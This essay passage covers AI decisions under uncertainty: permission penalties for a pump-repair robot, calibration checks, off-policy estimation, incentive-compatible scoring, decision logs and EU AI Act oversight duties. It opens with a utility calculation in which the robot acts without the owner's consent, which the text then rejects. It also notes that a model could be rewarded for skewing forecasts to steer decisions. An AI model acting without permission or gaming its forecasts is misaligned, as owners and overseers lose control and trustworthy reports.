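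One response is to add to the utilities a penalty for acting without permission. Suppose the penalty is 20 and the robot is 97% sure that the owner would allow the replacement. Going ahead is worth 0.95 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.35. If asking the owner lowers utility by 0.5, and the robot proceeds only if she agrees, asking is worth 0.97 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.42, so it should ask. But if the owner is busy and asking lowers utility by 0.7, asking is worth only 0.22, and the robot should replace the pump without her consent.

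Few owners would accept that a robot may proceed just because they are hard to reach. A safer rule requires the robot to have permission before it compares any utilities. If it is unsure, it has to ask the owner, because a mechanic can explain how to replace the pump but can't authorize the work.

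## Checking the confidence afterwards and assigning responsibility

Suppose the staff approved a repair because the model put the chance of a minor fault at 80%, and the repair failed. The 80% may have been wrong, somebody may have misused it, or the staff may have been unlucky. One failure is only weak evidence that the figure was wrong, since repairs fail 20% of the time if it is right and 40% of the time if only 60% of faults are minor. Fifty such repairs give much stronger evidence. If the 80% is right, about ten will fail, and the chance of 20 or more failures is below one in a thousand.

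This check works because every repair reveals the fault, but it tests only the forecast of the pump's state. Whether repair was the best action also depends on how replacement would have gone, which nobody observes once the pump has been repaired. The earlier examples assumed that replacement was always worth 40, but in a real plant that figure is an estimate too, because new pumps can arrive late or break down early.

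### Learning about the action nobody took

The staff can find out what replacement is worth by making a few of the choices at random. If a random draw sends 5% of the pumps for replacement, those pumps are a fair sample of the rest, and each one represents 20.

The weights matter most when the chance of replacement differs between pumps. Suppose the plant is readier to experiment on older pumps:

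| Pumps | Chance of replacement | Number replaced | Average result | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 newer | 5% | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 200 older | 20% | 40 | 80 | 5 |

The plain average of the 80 results is 55, which is too high because half of them come from older pumps. The weighted total is 40 × 30 × 20 + 40 × 80 × 5 = 40,000. Dividing by 1,000 pumps gives 40, the correct average value per pump of replacing them all.

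This method is called inverse propensity scoring, and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) traces it to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. It can estimate the value of any new policy *π* from *n* cases handled under an old policy *π*₀:

(1/*n*) Σ *rᵢ* · *π*(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*) / *π*₀(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*),

where *oᵢ* is what the model observed in case *i*, *aᵢ* is the action taken and *rᵢ* is the result. The log must therefore hold four things for each case, which Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, list as the context, the action, the probability of choosing it and the feedback. Companies can easily forget to log the probability, and they may be unable to reconstruct it later.

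Large weights make the estimate noisy. Suppose a replacement is worth 100 in 60% of cases and −50 in the rest, for an average of 40. If the plant replaced all 1,000 pumps, the standard error of the average would be about 2. If it instead replaces 5% at random and counts each one 20 times, the standard error is about 12, so the plant could easily miss that repair is better by 20.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes inverse weighting and a common refinement of it, the doubly robust estimate. The doubly robust estimate starts from a predicted result for every case and uses the weights only to correct the prediction errors. Here it would reduce the standard error only from 12 to about 10, because most of the variation is due to chance and no prediction could remove it.

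Neither method can evaluate an action that the old policy never took or took too rarely, as *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains. The plant also cannot treat its mechanics' overrides as random choices. A mechanic who replaces the pumps that knock is choosing the ones most likely to have major faults, so their results are weak evidence about the quiet pumps.

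Random replacements also lose value, 20 each on average, or 1 per pump if 5% of pumps are replaced at random. The plant could reduce the loss to 4 per replacement by experimenting only where the model's estimated chance of a minor fault is about 72%, which makes repair worth 44. But it would then learn only about borderline pumps. A hospital couldn't randomly leave a likely melanoma untreated to improve its records.

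### Advisers whose forecasts decide what happens

Randomization also solves an incentive problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an expert expects a lower score whenever she reports anything other than her true belief. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) uses the example of a mayor who asks the local forecaster about the weekend's weather. The reward that Fan and colleagues used in training, 1 minus the squared error, is strictly proper.

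A repair has a result only if someone orders it, whereas the weekend's weather doesn't depend on what the mayor decides. Suppose the staff choose the action with the higher forecast chance of success and pay the adviser according to how accurately she forecast its result. She believes repair has a 60% chance of success and replacement 10%.

| Her report | Action taken | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|
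| Repair 60%, replacement 10% | Repair | 0.76 |
| Repair 5%, replacement 10% | Replacement | 0.91 |

The forecaster earns more by understating the repair's chance of success, because the owner then chooses replacement, whose near-certain failure she can predict more accurately. Nobody will catch the lie, since nobody will attempt the repair. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reports that changing the scoring rule does not reliably solve this as long as the owner always takes the action with the best forecast.

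The owner can solve it by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing the adviser's score by the probability of the chosen action. The adviser's expected payment is then the sum of her scores for both actions, whichever one her report favours. She expects 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 if she reports honestly and 0.46 + 0.91 = 1.37 if she lies.

Economists have studied this mainly in decision markets, where several experts forecast the result of each action and the owner uses their combined forecasts to choose one. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem by Chen and co-authors that such a market is strictly proper if and only if every action has a non-zero probability of being chosen. It also describes an exception, under certain conditions, for experts who report simultaneously. They can't be sure which action their own report will lead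 to, and this uncertainty serves the same purpose as choosing the action at random.

The drawback is that the owner must sometimes take an action the experts think is worse. She can make this rare, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities make the payments highly variable and expose her to large losses. At a probability of 5%, a perfect score on the rare action pays 20, and at 1% it pays 100.

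These results concern experts who maximize their expected score. A model would be in the same position if its training rewarded accurate confidence and its forecasts also determined which action people took. It might never learn to exploit that influence, but the reward would favour doing so.

### A record made before acting

A good average record doesn't explain a particular failure. To explain one, the owner needs to know what information the model and the staff had when they chose. They should record it before acting, because after a flood people tend to remember having had doubts.

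| Entry | Example for one pump |
|---|---|
| Evidence and model version | Sensor readings at 09:10, version 3 |
| Options considered | Repair, replace |
| Utilities assumed | Repair 100 or −100, replacement 40 |
| Confidence | 80% chance of a minor fault |
| Threshold | Repair above 70% |
| Chance of taking each action | Repair 95%, replacement 5% |
| Decision | Repair |
| Who could override it | The shift supervisor, who approved it at 09:12 |

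A reviewer could already see that it was a mistake not to list opening the casing as an option. Opening it, at a cost of 10, would have been worth 18 more than an immediate repair.

The decision needs its own entry because a model's actions can change while its stated confidence hardly does, as happened with Aggarwal's models. Inferring the decision later from a model's prose is also risky. Aggarwal compared a program that accepted only the label "DECISION" with one that also accepted labels such as "RESPONSE", and the measured rates differed by up to 100 percentage points for some groups of replies.

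The entry on overrides is just as important when people and models share the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording each transfer of authority, each point where a person checked the work, and who owned the final decision. If one agent reads the sensors, another estimates costs and a third orders the repair, no single agent's log will contain the whole decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) therefore proposes a trace shared between agents, but leaves its formal specification to future work.

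With such records and the results of similar cases, the plant can separate four explanations for a failed repair. It could divide responsibility like this:

| Explanation | What the records show | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | About 80% of the pumps given 80% had minor faults, and the threshold suited the costs | Nobody is to blame, and the plant bears a loss it had accepted |
| Miscalibrated model | Only 60% of the pumps given 80% had minor faults | The developer, or the plant if it used the model on kinds of pump nobody had tested |
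| Wrong threshold | The rule assumed −100 for a failed repair, but this one caused a flood worth −900 | Whoever set or approved the utilities |
| Ignored warning | The model gave 60% and advised replacement, but the supervisor ordered a repair | The supervisor, if she had the time and authority to follow the advice |

In the third case the threshold should have been 94%, so a perfectly calibrated confidence of 80% would still have led to the wrong action. In the fourth, the supervisor may have had a good reason, such as a recent inspection, and the record should include that reason. Several explanations can be true at once, and a court might divide liability differently.

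### When equally accurate models disagree

A person harmed by a recommendation may also complain that an equally accurate model would have recommended something else. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are plainly healthy, 40 are plainly ill and 20 are doubtful cases, half of them ill. One model groups ten of the doubtful patients, five of them ill, with the healthy and the other ten with the ill. A second model does the reverse. If each model gives its healthier 50 a 10% chance of illness and the others a 90% chance, both are calibrated and equally accurate. But if doctors treat anyone above 50%, whether each of the 20 doubtful patients gets treated depends on which model the doctors use.

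Making the models' probabilities agree seems an obvious remedy, and an earlier algorithm called Reconcile does this. It finds cases where two models differ and uses past results to correct the less accurate one. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, prove that this can make decisions worse. With one set of numbers that fits their proof, the example looks like this:

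| | Healthy patient | Ill patient | Average squared error | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | 1 of 2 |
| Model 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | 2 of 2 |
| Model 1 after Reconcile | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | 2 of 2 |

Half of the patients are ill, but Model 1 gives an average probability of 30%, so Reconcile raises both of its forecasts by 20 points. Model 1's squared error falls, but its forecasts now lead to treating the healthy patient and not the ill one. The example proves that this can happen, but not that it is common. Both models have a higher squared error than a model that gives everybody a probability of 50%, which would have an error of 0.25.

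Du and colleagues' own algorithm, ReDCal, looks for disagreements about actions:

1. It finds the largest group of cases where the models recommend two particular different actions and at least one model predicts a meaningful difference between them.
2. It checks past results to see which model misjudged that difference more, and shifts that model's forecasts for the group by their average error.
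3. It applies decision calibration to the corrected model within the group.

It repeats these steps until every such group is smaller than a chosen share of the population. Du and colleagues prove that neither model's squared error rises, and that the losses from each model's decisions rise by at most an amount the user can make as small as they like. Similar guarantees hold for new cases if there is enough fresh data.

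ReDCal was tested on skin-lesion images with two networks, each about 88% accurate. On new images, it reduced the losses from treatment decisions more than Reconcile did, but reduced squared error less. Running it after ordinary decision calibration reduced the losses further. The results on ImageNet photographs were similar.

But models can agree and still be wrong about a particular person. In the example with 100 patients, ReDCal would move forecasts for the doubtful cases towards 50% until the models recommended the same action, and that action would still be wrong for about half of those patients. ReDCal also needs the true diagnosis for past cases and a known loss for each action, so it can't replace the random choices described above. A hospital could instead record the disagreement and treat it as a reason to order another test.

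### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers who develop high-risk systems and the deployers who use them. The most relevant provisions are Articles 12 to 15, which the European Commission publishes online.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Automatic logs of events relevant to risks and to monitoring | Whether to log the options, utilities, confidence and threshold for each decision |
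| 13, instructions | The expected accuracy, how the provider measured it and, where applicable, help in interpreting the output | How often a stated 80% proves right |
| 14, human oversight | People who can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | When the system should ask them |
| 15, accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy, declared with its metrics | Which metrics to use |

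None of the four articles mentions calibration or requires a system to state its confidence. A provider could try to comply by declaring that its model is right 80% of the time, even if the model reports 95% confidence in every case. Article 13 arguably rules this out, because it requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which is hard if "95%" means 80%. Technical standards could explicitly require stated confidence to match accuracy.

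These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the four articles from 2 August 2026 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

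The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the four articles apply directly. A pump-repairing robot that counts as machinery would instead have to meet equivalent requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery rules by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit some of the duties where existing law gives at least the same protection.

Researchers disagree about how much Article 12 demands. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and models decide together. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and relies more on Article 14, since a record nobody can interpret can't show that oversight was possible. The second reading fits the text better. Article 12 sets a detailed minimum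 only for remote biometric identification, and even there it lists only the times of use, the database searched, the matching data and the people who verified the result. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) also concludes that the Act requires a log of events but not an explanation of each decision.

Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, according to *ComplianceAtlas* (2026). A plant that kept its logs for only six months would delete the confidence figure before anyone knew whether a repair that has to last a year had succeeded.

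*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. It argues that oversight is meaningful only if the mechanism that decides when to call a person is well calibrated. That is a sensible condition for a working system, but Article 14 doesn't state it.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, so it doesn't legally require anyone to report calibrated confidence.

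### Whether a probability shifts the blame

A stated probability might mainly protect the provider. When a repair fails, the provider can point out that it gave a one-in-five chance of failure and that the supervisor chose to go ahead. Article 14 of the AI Act could strengthen this defence. It requires providers to help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and a provider might claim that this warning transferred the risk. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes.

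The objection is strong when the supervisor can't use the number. If she has 20 seconds for each case, no way to open the casing and a manager who complains about every delay, then showing her "80%" exposes her to blame without giving her a real choice. But hiding the figure would leave her with the same risk and less information, and would make it harder for her to show later that the model had been overconfident. A fairer rule would let the provider rely on the probability only if it was calibrated for that use, and let the plant blame the supervisor only if she had the time, information and authority to act on it.

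A provider could also protect itself by understating the model's confidence, so that the supervisor had to make every decision. The staff would then replace some pumps they should have repaired, but the supervisor could use the plant's inspection records to show that the model's stated confidence was too low.
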